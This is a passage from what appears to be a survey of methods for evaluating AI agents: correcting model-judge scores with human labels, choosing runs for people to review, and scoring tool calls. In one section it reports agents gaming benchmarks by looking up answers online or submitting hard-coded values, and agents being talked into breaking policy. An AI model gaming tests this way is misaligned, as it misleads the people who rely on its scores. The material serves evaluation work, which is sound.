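Two newer methods try to get more from the same labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) starts from maximum likelihood, which finds the success rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed verdicts most probable. Chen and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, maximum likelihood is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. With few labels, however, the estimated error rates can be implausible, so Shen and colleagues use the labelled runs to limit those rates. In the first case above, the judge passed 34 of 70 bad runs, so their method would keep its estimated false-pass rate among bad runs between roughly 42% and 55%.

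The limits add a little bias but reduce variance. On tests of toxicity and safety classification, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version that sorts items into groups by the judge's confidence and corrects each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. If the limits are wrong and stay fixed, more data will not remove the bias, so the method is best suited to small samples. The method also uses the same labels to set its intervals for the error rates and to compute the estimate. This works in the experiments, but the theory does not cover it.

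Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, instead discard some of the judge's verdicts. A judge may be informative about one kind of run and misleading about another, and if these effects cancel, its overall correlation with people is near zero. PPI++ would then set λ near 0 and ignore the judge. In their constructed example, the predictions are positively correlated with the truth for half of the cases and negatively correlated for the other half. PPI++ gains nothing, but using only the predictions from the first half reduces the variance by up to 16%. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to the labelled and unlabelled data. Someone evaluating an agent might use the judge on shop tasks and rely on people for airline tasks, but they would first need labels to find out where the judge is informative.

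Researchers have not settled how many labels are enough. Arawjo's software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels for each system compared, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. Merad and colleagues' ordinary intervals need about 50 labels. With fewer, they use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. But in simulations, Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow in samples under 100. Even 50 labels may be too few for an agent that rarely fails. If it fails 5% of its runs, 30 labels will include one or two failures on average, too few to show much about how often the judge misses a failure.

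The standard error can be too small when the judge agrees with people on every labelled run. If they agree on all 30 runs, the judge's estimated error variance is zero. With an 80% pass rate on 2,000 other runs, the standard error is then 0.9 points, as if the judge could not err. Arawjo suggests adding one invented false pass and one invented false fail to the labels. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but raises the standard error to about 4.5 points, which much better reflects the uncertainty of having only 30 labels.

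### Labels from the wrong runs

If the runs that people label are not picked at random, the corrected success rate can be badly wrong, and this mistake is easy to make. In the first case, the judge passed 80% of runs and the true success rate is 65%. Suppose people label only runs that the judge passed. Of these, 34 in 160 are false passes, or 21%, so the corrected rate is 80% − 21% = 59%. If they label only runs that the judge failed, 4 in 40 are false fails, or 10%, so the corrected rate is 80% + 10% = 90%. Labelling an equal number of each, which may seem fair, gives 74%.

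Reviewing runs that customers complained about or skipping the longest transcripts causes the same problem. An evaluator may deliberately label some kinds of run more often than others, as Im did, but then has to know each run's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly. The choice of which runs to label also shouldn't depend on labels already collected, unless the method allows for it. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies PPI to AI evaluation assumes that the choice doesn't depend on earlier labels.

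A subtler mistake is to use the same labels both to improve the judge and to correct its scores. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until its errors on the 200 labelled runs disappear, the judge will do better on those runs than on the other 2,000, so the correction will be too small. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated a similar situation by fitting a prediction rule to the labels and then correcting its predictions with the same labels. When a tenth of the data had labels, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so about 58% of the time. When three-tenths had labels, they did so 91% of the time. Developing the judge on one set of labelled runs and correcting its scores with another avoids this problem.

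The formula can also understate the standard error when the labelled runs include repeated attempts at the same task. Agent benchmarks usually run each task several times, and a judge that misreads a task's requirements is likely to misread them every time. Suppose the 200 labelled runs are four attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the judge makes the same error on all four. The labels then provide only 50 independent observations of the judge's error, and they contribute 5.8 points to the standard error, twice the 2.9 that the formula gives.

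The ordinary formula is fine if the company picked individual runs at random and only wants to know the success rate across these 2,200 runs. Its interval is too narrow if the company wants to predict how the agent will do on new tasks, or if people labelled whole groups of attempts. Merad and colleagues recommend labelling every run in a randomly chosen group and using the groups' averages as the data. With this method, their ordinary intervals need about 50 labelled groups, which is a lot for a benchmark like Im's with 90 tasks. Arawjo's main function doesn't yet allow judge correction with repeated runs.

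### Reusing a correction for another agent

Basic PPI does not justify reusing one measurement of the judge's errors for every new version of an agent, even though labelling 200 runs each time is expensive. Suppose the first judge keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, and a company tests a better agent that succeeds 90% of the time. The judge will pass about 92% of its runs. Subtracting the old 15 points gives 77%, which is too low because the new agent has fewer bad runs for the judge to pass by mistake.

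The sensitivity-and-specificity formula would correctly return 90%. This is its one real advantage, but it depends on the judge grading both agents equally well. Suppose instead that the new agent succeeds only 55% of the time but writes more convincing closing messages, so the judge passes 70% of its failed runs instead of 49%. The judge passes 85% of its runs overall. Subtracting 15 points gives 70%, and the formula gives 75%. Both methods rank the new agent above the old one, although it is 10 points worse.

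The error rates do vary in practice. In Lù and colleagues' web runs, the GPT-4o judge overstated the success rate far more for the agent built on Qwen2.5-VL than for the one built on Llama 3.3. One possible cause of such differences is that judges favour models similar to themselves.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied estimating a judge's error rates on one model's answers and using them to correct its scores for another's. If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, the correction introduces a bias proportional to 1/J, which is largest when the judge is poor. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction made the comparison worse than no correction. Separate PPI++ corrections for each model kept coverage close to the intended level.

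Fiedler also compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In mathematics, the judges graded both models about equally well. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and a shared correction produced a confidently negative difference between the models when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference before sharing a correction. But that requires labels for each model, so sharing a correction avoids much less labelling than hoped.

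Correcting each version's scores with its own human labels can reveal an improvement that a biased judge hides. Arawjo constructed an example in which a judge that favours long texts scored a system's plain-writing version 0.08 points lower than the original on a 25-point scale. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the plain version was ahead by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge had looked trustworthy because its agreement score was 0.83 out of 1, but that score mostly reflected how well it separated good texts from bad ones within each version.

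Even the same agent may need new labels over time, because customers' requests, prompts and tools change. Divekar lists this drift among the method's limitations, since the judge's errors on last month's runs may not match its errors on this month's.

### Human labels that are wrong

Everything above assumes that the human labels are correct. PPI estimates the share of runs that these annotators would pass under these criteria, so the corrected rate will be too high if the annotators are too lenient. This can happen when annotators overlook faults that the judge finds, as they probably did in the study of verifiers for computer-use agents. The company would then wrongly count some of the runs that the judge was right to fail as false fails.

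Random labelling errors don't cancel out either. If the true success rate is 65% and annotators mislabel a random tenth of both successful and failed runs, they will pass 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 62% of runs. More judge verdicts can't fix this, as they only narrow the interval around 62%. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), which compares PPI with a rival correction method, also treats expert labels as correct and leaves errors in them to future work.

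*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect graders and infers their error rates from the pattern of agreement among them, so it doesn't need a perfect standard. The method requires the graders' mistakes to be independent once the true answer and known features of the item, such as its difficulty, are taken into account. Judges that read the same transcript may well fail to meet this condition. If confident closing messages mislead model judges in general, as Advani's results suggest, several judges will pass the same bad run, and their agreement will look like evidence that the run was good. The paper recommends PPI and similar methods instead when reliable human labels are available and independence is doubtful.

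It therefore makes sense for most companies to spend part of the labelling budget on making each label more accurate. With the first judge, having one person label 200 runs gives a standard error of about 2.8 points under PPI++. Having two people label the same 100 runs and settle their disagreements raises it to about 4 points. If the second person's reading removes a bias of more than about 3 points, the 100 runs labelled twice give the better estimate.

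## Which runs should people read themselves?

A company that can have people read only 100 of its 1,000 runs has to choose which 100. The correction in the previous section needs a random sample, or at least a known probability of selection for each run. But when most runs succeed, reviewers reading a random sample spend most of their time on runs with nothing wrong. Reviewers who want to find faults choose runs where they expect them, and the sample that turns up the most faults usually gives a poor estimate of the success rate.

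### Agreed and disputed runs

Suppose an outcome check and a model judge grade 1,000 runs. Both pass 900 of them, and they disagree on the other 100. People read 50 runs from each group and pass 45 of the agreed runs and 20 of the disputed ones. That makes 65 passes in 100 readings, but 65% is the wrong estimate, because disputed runs make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the total. Weighting each group by its size gives

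0.9 × 45/50 + 0.1 × 20/50 = 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85

or 85%. The same sum works run by run. An agreed run had a 1 in 18 chance of selection, so its label counts for 18 runs, and a disputed run's label counts for 2. That makes 45 × 18 + 20 × 2 = 850 passes in 1,000.

These rates imply about 150 bad runs, 60 among the disputed runs and 90 among those both evaluators passed. The 90 is a rough estimate because it is based on five fails in 50 readings, and the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to nearly 200. The table shows what the company would find on average in 100 readings, depending on which runs it chose to read.

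| Runs that people read | Bad runs found among the disputed | Bad runs found among the agreed | Standard error of the success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 6 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 90 agreed, 10 disputed | 6 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 50 agreed, 50 disputed | 30 | 5 | 3.9 |
| All 100 disputed | 60 | 0 | No estimate possible |

Reading only the disputed runs finds four times as many bad runs as a random audit, so it suits a developer looking for bugs. But it misses all 90 bad runs that both evaluators passed. The equal split is a compromise, but even with the right weights it estimates the success rate less precisely than a plain random sample.

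The second row, which samples each group in proportion to its size, is the most precise, and it needs no information beyond the automatic verdicts. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested a finer version, sorting items into ten bins by automatic score and sampling each bin in proportion to its size. They had human labels for every item, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. On three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers, sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. With the bins, even the best possible linear prediction-powered correction removed at most about 5% of the remaining error, because binning and the correction use much the same information. Ten bins can be too many when there are few labels. With 100 labels on a collection that already had four task groups, most of the 40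 bins received only two labels each, and five bins per group worked better.

### Errors that every automatic evaluator makes

Adding more judges may still leave many errors undetected, because the judges can all be wrong on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. For each item, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

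Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could raise this above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%.

The task is very different from grading an agent's run. Kohli also deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. But agent runs contain many things that can lead judges to make the same mistakes, such as the confident closing messages in Advani's study. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and another kind of automatic grader were correlated,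 and that passing cases from one to the other improved results only slightly.

A random audit can find such errors because it selects runs regardless of what the evaluators concluded, but it can easily miss rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous in one run out of 500, a random audit of 100 runs has only about an 18% chance of including one of those failures.

### Runs that look suspicious

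Warning signs that take little compute to detect can help people find useful runs without a model judge. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) wrote simple rules that search a log for a customer rephrasing a request or asking for a human, for failed or repeated tool calls, and for expressions of thanks, which might mark a good example. They used three methods to select 100 runs each from the original airline and shop benchmark. Three annotators, who did not know how a run had been selected, judged whether it would give a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

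| How the runs were selected | Useful to a developer | Useful, among runs the benchmark passed | Passed by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 41.3% | 63% |
| At least ten customer messages | 74% | 50.0% | 30% |
| Warning signs | 82% | 66.7% | 48% |

Selecting runs by warning signs works clearly better than random selection, even among successful runs. Its advantage over picking long conversations is not statistically significant overall. The last column shows the error in a success rate estimated from either selected sample.

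These rules would probably miss the run in which the airline agent cancelled B-4471. No tool call failed, nothing was repeated, and the customer had no reason to complain because they believed the agent's closing message.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, sends a run to a person when its judges reach materially different verdicts, when a judge's confidence is low, or when fixed checks establish what the agent did but not whether it was right to do it. The last condition is good because it covers cases where more computation would not help. The material given to the reviewer is less well designed. It includes each judge's verdict and confidence, so the label that is supposed to settle the case is not independent of the judges.

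Some runs remain unclear after review. *OpenClawBench* (2026) puts these in a separate tier, which seems better than guessing a category and using the guess as a reference label.

### Passing on the verdicts a judge is unsure of

A judge's stated confidence is a tempting way to divide the work, but models tend to be overconfident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human labels to find out how much confidence is enough. The evaluator first chooses a target, for example 90% agreement with people. The method then works as follows:

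1. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence score on a few hundred cases that people have labelled.
2. Starting from a very high threshold, a program counts the judge's disagreements with people among the cases above it, and calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be.
3. The program lowers the threshold step by step and stops before that upper limit exceeds 10%.
4. On new cases, the judge's verdict stands if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model, and finally to nobody, which in practice means a person.

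The second step is strict: with 100 labelled cases above the threshold and a 10% chance of error allowed, the test permits at most five disagreements, even though six would be a rate of only 6%. This strictness gives the method at least a 90% chance of choosing thresholds that meet the target, provided the new cases resemble the labelled ones.

Jung and colleagues also replaced the judge's stated confidence with a better measure. They prompted the model five times, each time with example verdicts from a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities it gave. On comparisons of summaries, with 500 labelled cases and a 90% target, a chain of three models judged 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its stated probability was at least 0.9 covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42.0% of trials.

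The guarantee covers only average agreement on the accepted cases, so up to a tenth of those verdicts may still be wrong, and nobody reads those cases to catch the errors. A company that wants a success rate still has to audit a random sample of the accepted cases and read all the others, which made up 44% of the total in this example.

Nobody in that study graded agents. If a judge's confidence barely differs between good and bad runs, as with Advani's false successes, the threshold may have to be so high that people read nearly every run.

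### Putting labels where they are most informative

According to statistical theory, the ideal number of runs to label from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its human verdicts. In the example with 1,000 runs, this gives about 85 agreed and 15 disputed runs. The gain over a split proportional to size alone, 90 and 10, is negligible. It can be large in other cases, but nobody knows how much a group's verdicts vary until people have labelled some of its runs.

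Liu and colleagues tried to estimate that variation from the automatic scores. They tested 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, with a human verdict on whether the evidence supports each answer. Compared with proportional sampling, the method's effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scorer gave its top group of answers near-certain scores, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to five. People had accepted only 77% of those answers, so the method had moved labels away from a group where the scorer was overconfident.

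Adaptive sampling avoids some of this by using early labels to choose which runs to label next, but it is only worth using if it beats a strong simple method. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one adaptive procedure did better than comparable random selection for 18 of the 19 systems, but better than proportional sampling within score bins for only four. In another adaptive design, which pooled all the labels, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

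Rankings of models are a more natural use, because a platform can stop comparing models whose order is already clear. Saving those comparisons matters because rankings can be very uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, the model-voting website, could plausibly have held any rank from 1 to 29. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, from November 2026, shows how to choose comparisons based on earlier votes and still get a valid ranking. The platform records the probability of selecting each pair of models and divides each vote's contribution by the probability for its pair, just as the agreed runs above counted for 18 each. Without this step, pairs that the platform chose often would have too much influence, and the ranking could be wrong no matter how many votes came in.

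The method also uses a model judge's predictions, corrected as in PPI++ but with a separate weight for each pair of models. The platform needs less random sampling when the judge is better, but the paper proves that under realistic conditions an imperfect judge never removes the need for it. In simulations with synthetic pairwise comparisons, the method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% for the same precision. That figure is only a rough guide to what a company grading agent runs might save.

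### Searching the logs for particular behaviour

An agent that looks up the answer to a test question will pass an outcome check, and will often get past a judge or a hurried person too, because the answer is correct. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They searched the logs from a subset of these runs with Docent, a program that uses language models to look for behaviour the researchers have described, such as taking a shortcut or ignoring an instruction. People then checked a sample of the flagged logs.

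In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, describes one case in which the dataset appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's web search, and the agent opened the page and took the answer. Other agents submitted hard-coded values when they could not reproduce a result. In the airline tasks, agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card. The search also revealed that the worked examples for a ready-made agent in the airline benchmark's official code included real test tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues discarded that agent's results.

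People checked logs that the models had flagged, so they learned how many flags were right but little about how many cases the models missed. The true number of cases is therefore at least eight.

Reading logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, started with airline tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Using model judges and a manual check, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average chance of succeeding five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models, which implies an average of only about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Removing tasks that agents almost always fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the increase shows that the original score was too low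 only to the extent that the faults are real. Anthropic reports a larger increase, from 42% to 95% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the science benchmark CORE-Bench, after fixing errors in the tasks and grading and giving the model a less restrictive harness.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the model that searches the logs against human labels that nobody used to refine its instructions. They also suggest labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged runs. Estimates from such a sample again need to be weighted by the size of each group. Suppose the model flags 50 of 1,000 runs. People confirm 45 of these and find one missed case among 50 unflagged runs. That rate implies about 19 missed cases among all 950 unflagged runs, so the model caught about 45 of 64 cases, or 70%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 45 of 46, or 98%.

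### Vetoes and averages

Anthropic describes three ways to combine several graders' verdicts on a run: a weighted score that must reach a threshold, a rule that every grader must pass the run, and a mixture of the two. It recommends using fixed checks where possible and model judges elsewhere, with a separate judge for each quality. It also recommends allowing the judges to answer "Unknown".

Some checks need a veto, so that failing one fails the whole run. In the airline example, suppose the company gives equal weight to four criteria: the right booking, confirmation from the customer, courtesy and a reasonable number of calls. The agent that cancelled B-4471 fails only the first, so it scores 75% and passes if the threshold is 70%, even though courtesy shouldn't make up for cancelling the wrong ticket. *TRACER* (2026), which predicts agents' failures from signs of uncertainty at each step,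 supports this in a different setting. Breakdowns tended to come from a few sharp spikes in these signals. Taking the maximum preserved the spikes, while adding the signals together diluted them.

But vetoes make false fails add up. If a run must pass five checks and each wrongly fails 5% of good runs independently, about 23% of good runs will fail. A veto therefore suits a rule that a program can check almost without error, such as whether the agent changed a booking that the policy protects. GPT-5.6 Sol with the full policy would be a poor choice for a veto, because it failed 40 of 55 good runs in Im's study. A judge like that is better used to choose runs for people to read.

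### One score or a profile

Combining separate measures into a single score has advantages. A team choosing between two versions of an agent must eventually rank them, and fixing the weights beforehand forces it to state its priorities. If it keeps the measures separate, it can emphasise whichever one favours its preferred version. With ten independent measures, even two identical agents have about a 40% chance of showing at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

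The weights used to average the scores may decide which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A completes 90% of tasks but makes a forbidden change in 4% of runs, while agent B completes 85% and makes a forbidden change in 1%. A ranks higher as long as one forbidden change counts for less than 1.67 completed tasks. A bank and a restaurant would choose very different weights, and neither could apply its own if only the average were published.

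Benchmarks that score only success give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same consistency score on the airline tasks, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini. The comparison covers only 13 tasks, but a company with persistent customers would want to know about the difference.

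A profile can narrow the choice of agent without weighting the measures. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and mark the agents that no other agent, or mixture of agents, beats on both. On average, fewer than a third of the models qualified on each benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash qualified on seven of nine benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most expensive models, on one of eight. Users still have to decide, for example, whether GPT-5's 30% on a science benchmark is worth about five times the cost of o4-mini's 27%. Princeton University's *HAL* website has since added a separate dashboard for consistency, robustness and safety.

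A profile seems easier to justify for published results, whose readers have different needs, than within one company that has already set its vetoes, where a single score is easier to justify. Even that company has reason to keep the separate figures, because a change in one of them can make the score out of date. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, which would have had this effect on any score that included its cost.

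## What do tool-use metrics measure, and what do they show beyond success rates?

Tool-use metrics score the tool calls in a run. They can distinguish an agent that chooses the wrong tools from one that chooses the right tools but gives them the wrong arguments, even if both have the same success rate. Most compare the run with a reference trajectory, a sequence of calls that somebody recorded in advance as a correct way to do the task. The scores take very little computation and often locate a fault, but they can rank a failed run above a successful one.

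### Scoring the airline run

In the airline example, the customer wanted to cancel booking B-4417. A suitable reference has three calls: `find_user`, `get_booking` with B-4417, and `cancel_booking` with B-4417. The agent made an unnecessary `search_flights` call after finding the customer, then cancelled the wrong booking, B-4471.

Exact match is the strictest metric. It is 1 if the agent's calls are identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, so the flight search alone brings it to 0. Inclusion is the share of the reference's calls that appear anywhere in the run. The agent called all three required tools, so inclusion by name is 1. F1 also penalises needless calls. Three of the agent's four calls went to required tools, which gives a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1:

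F1 by name = 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) ≈ 0.86

If a match also requires the right arguments, the cancellation no longer counts. Precision falls to 2/4 and recall to 2/3, so F1 with arguments is about 0.57, though the outcome is a failure with either score.

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, use inclusion by name, which they call query coverage, and three other scores:

- Tool selection is 1 − (missing tools + extra tools)/(tools in the reference). Here it is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.
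- Argument structure gives a call 1 if it has exactly the expected argument names, 0.5 if it has those and others, and 0 if any are missing or the tool is not in the reference. The average over the agent's four calls is 0.75.
- Sequence accuracy is the share of positions in the reference at which the agent called the same tool. Here only the first position matches, so it is 0.33.

The argument-structure score does not depend on argument values, so cancelling the wrong booking does not lower it. The agent loses a quarter of a point on this metric only because of the flight search. Sequence accuracy is low because the flight search moved every later call back by one position. If the agent had searched for flights after the cancellation, sequence accuracy would have been 1. A less strict test of order checks only the dependencies between calls, such as whether `get_booking` comes before `cancel_booking`,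 and this run passes it.

Exact matching can be too strict for free-text argument values, because two differently worded search queries may mean the same thing. *From Text to Voice* (2026) therefore requires exact matches for tool names and non-text values, and gives text values a similarity score. This works well for search queries, but booking numbers are usually stored as text too, so B-4471 could get partial credit when the correct number is B-4417.

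Some scores need no reference. *ASTRA* (2026), a system for training agents, computes the share of calls that return a valid response and the share that are necessary. The airline run scores 4/4 and 3/4. The 4/4 is misleading because the airline's cancellation tool accepts forbidden cancellations without an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) contrasts this with a shop's tool that checks whether an order can be cancelled and refuses if it can't. The same kind of mistake therefore counts as a call error in the shop and as a successful call at the airline.

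Suppose two other agents handle the same request and both cancel B-4417. One calls `list_bookings` instead of `get_booking`. This is an invented tool that returns the purchase time and ticket type of every booking the customer has. The other calls `find_user` and then cancels immediately, because the customer said she had bought the ticket that morning.

| Score | Cancels the wrong booking | Uses a different lookup | Skips the lookup |
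|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusion by name | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1 by name | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| F1 with arguments | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Tool selection | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Argument structure | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Sequence accuracy | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Final database | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

F1 computed on tool names alone ranks the failed run first. Including the arguments in the comparison corrects that, but of the two successful agents, the one that skipped the lookup still scores higher than the more careful one, which checked the booking with a different tool. This is because leaving out a required call lowers only recall, while replacing it with another tool also lowers precision.

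### From ToolBench to the Berkeley leaderboard

ToolBench (2023) was an early large test of multi-step tool use, with tools drawn from RapidAPI, a marketplace of web services. Its two scores, a pass rate and a win rate against another model's solution, covered only the final result, according to *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT judged whether a solution passed, and Verma and colleagues cite 87.1% agreement with human judgements.

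*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* grades the tool calls themselves. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain that the field had lacked a standard test partly because it is hard to decide when a call is valid. They parse each call and compare its structure with an accepted answer, without running the tool. This method is fast enough for thousands of functions and works well for single requests that have one sensible call.

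The leaderboard has since moved towards longer tasks. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page on a third-party tracking site, version 4 has been current since July 2025. Tasks with web search and memory make up 40% of the overall score, and conversations with several turns make up 30%. The two categories of single requests and a test of whether the model refrains from calling a tool when none is relevant count for 10% each. On 26 October 2026 the tracker listed 56 model variants with scores from 7.2 to 77.5. It had recorded the top score in April, so the list may lag behind the best current models.

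In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed complete logs from four tool-use benchmarks. They agreed with the Berkeley leaderboard's score on 80% of 200 tasks and with τ²-Bench's on 90% of 112 shop tasks. Of 50 multi-turn Berkeley tasks examined more closely, 25 were scored as failures, and for 20 of those the recorded reason was that the simulated system had ended in the wrong state. In some of these 20 tasks, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the final state differed from the expected one only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

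The 80% comes from a single model, MiniMax M2.7, and the share could differ for other models. Vaghasiya and colleagues also offer a competing benchmark, for which they report 95.5% agreement. But the types of error are believable because they closely resemble those other researchers found in web and coding benchmarks.

### What trajectory scores locate

He et al. built TRAJECT-Bench to find out why tool-using models give wrong answers. It has 5,670 requests and 1,228 working tools in ten domains, such as travel, finance and music. Some requests need several independent calls, and others need a chain in which each call uses the result of the one before. Each request that needs independent calls comes in a simple version, which spells out what the user wants, and a hard version, which only implies it. In a hard version, for example, the user might ask for hotels with a good record, and the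 model has to infer that it should sort them by review score.

The table shows selected results for the hard requests. Exact match compares only tool names. A language model graded each final answer against a correct answer.

| Model | Exact match | Inclusion | Correct arguments | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.794 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.439 | 0.669 | 0.757 | 0.458 |
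| Kimi K2 | 0.321 | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.448 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.155 | 0.589 | 0.626 | 0.380 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.216 | 0.538 | 0.666 | 0.263 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.135 | 0.554 | 0.603 | 0.246 |

Claude 4 answered 90.5% of the simple requests correctly and 51.7% of the hard ones. The trajectory scores show that most of this drop came from failing to identify the tools it needed. Inclusion fell from 0.855 to 0.668, while the score for arguments fell only from 0.839 to 0.794. When the model found the right tool, it usually filled in the arguments correctly. A developer who saw only the final accuracy might have spent time trying to improve the arguments.

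Tool-use metrics most clearly diagnose failures in tool search. When there are too many tools to list in a prompt, developers often use a search program to pick the 20 that seem most relevant. On hard requests, one such program found only 58.5% of the required tools, even when limited to the right domain. Claude 4's exact match dropped from 0.445 to 0.031, and its final accuracy roughly halved to 0.264. The model can't call a tool that the search program leaves out, so final accuracy alone would have made the search program's failure look like a weakness of the model.

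Other differences are harder to interpret. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 had almost the same inclusion and final accuracy, but Kimi's exact match was much lower. This may be because Kimi made more needless calls or because its omissions were spread over more requests.

He et al. also found that exact match falls as tasks need more tools, with the steepest drop between three and five, which they call a bottleneck. Some of this pattern would probably appear even if every tool were equally hard to pick. If a model picked each tool correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would get every tool right in 73% of three-tool tasks, 59% of five-tool tasks and 48% of seven-tool tasks, so the largest drop would still be between three and five.

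Exact match is unusually fair on this benchmark because He and colleagues removed tools that did the same job, so each task could be scored against one reference. A company's own tools usually include such duplicates, which makes exact match less fair there.

### Scoring calls without one fixed reference

The obvious way to allow for different routes is to record all of them, but this is expensive and somebody will miss one. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, propose a method called TRACE that needs no reference. It stores each call's tool, input and result in a list called the evidence bank. A language model then uses the list to compute three scores:

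- Efficiency is the share of the collected evidence that is needed to derive the final answer.
- Hallucination is the share of steps at which the agent's written reasoning contains something that the earlier evidence doesn't support.
- Adaptivity applies after a tool fails. It is 1 if the agent acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative, and 0 if it gets stuck or repeats the same call.

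In the airline run, the flight search contributed nothing, so efficiency should be 3/4. The agent that used `list_bookings` would lose no points for its choice of tool, which is a clear improvement on the reference-based scores. But a strict grader could count the eligibility check as unnecessary, even though the policy requires it, because the result of `cancel_booking` is enough to derive the answer "your booking is cancelled".

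The hallucination score has a similar limit, since it grades the agent's reasoning and not the arguments in its tool calls. An agent could reason correctly about B-4417 and then type B-4471 into the call. Kim and colleagues also count true facts from the model's own memory as hallucinations, because they want to test whether the agent relies on its tools.

To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues took correct trajectories from GTA, a benchmark of tasks with images and tools, and produced several valid variants of each. They inserted needless steps, unsupported reasoning and recoveries from failed tools, and labelled every step. The table shows the percentage of steps labelled correctly by TRACE and by a plain judge that reads the whole trajectory.

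| Grading model | Efficiency, plain judge | Efficiency, TRACE | Hallucination, plain judge | Hallucination, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 93.8 |

The evidence bank clearly helps with efficiency on this dataset. On a second dataset, made from the m&m's benchmark, the four larger models gained less than two points or lost slightly. Adaptivity barely changed for them because the plain judge was already right more than 96% of the time.

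These percentages probably overstate how well both methods work. When most steps are sound, a judge that approves every step will also be right about most of them. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes.

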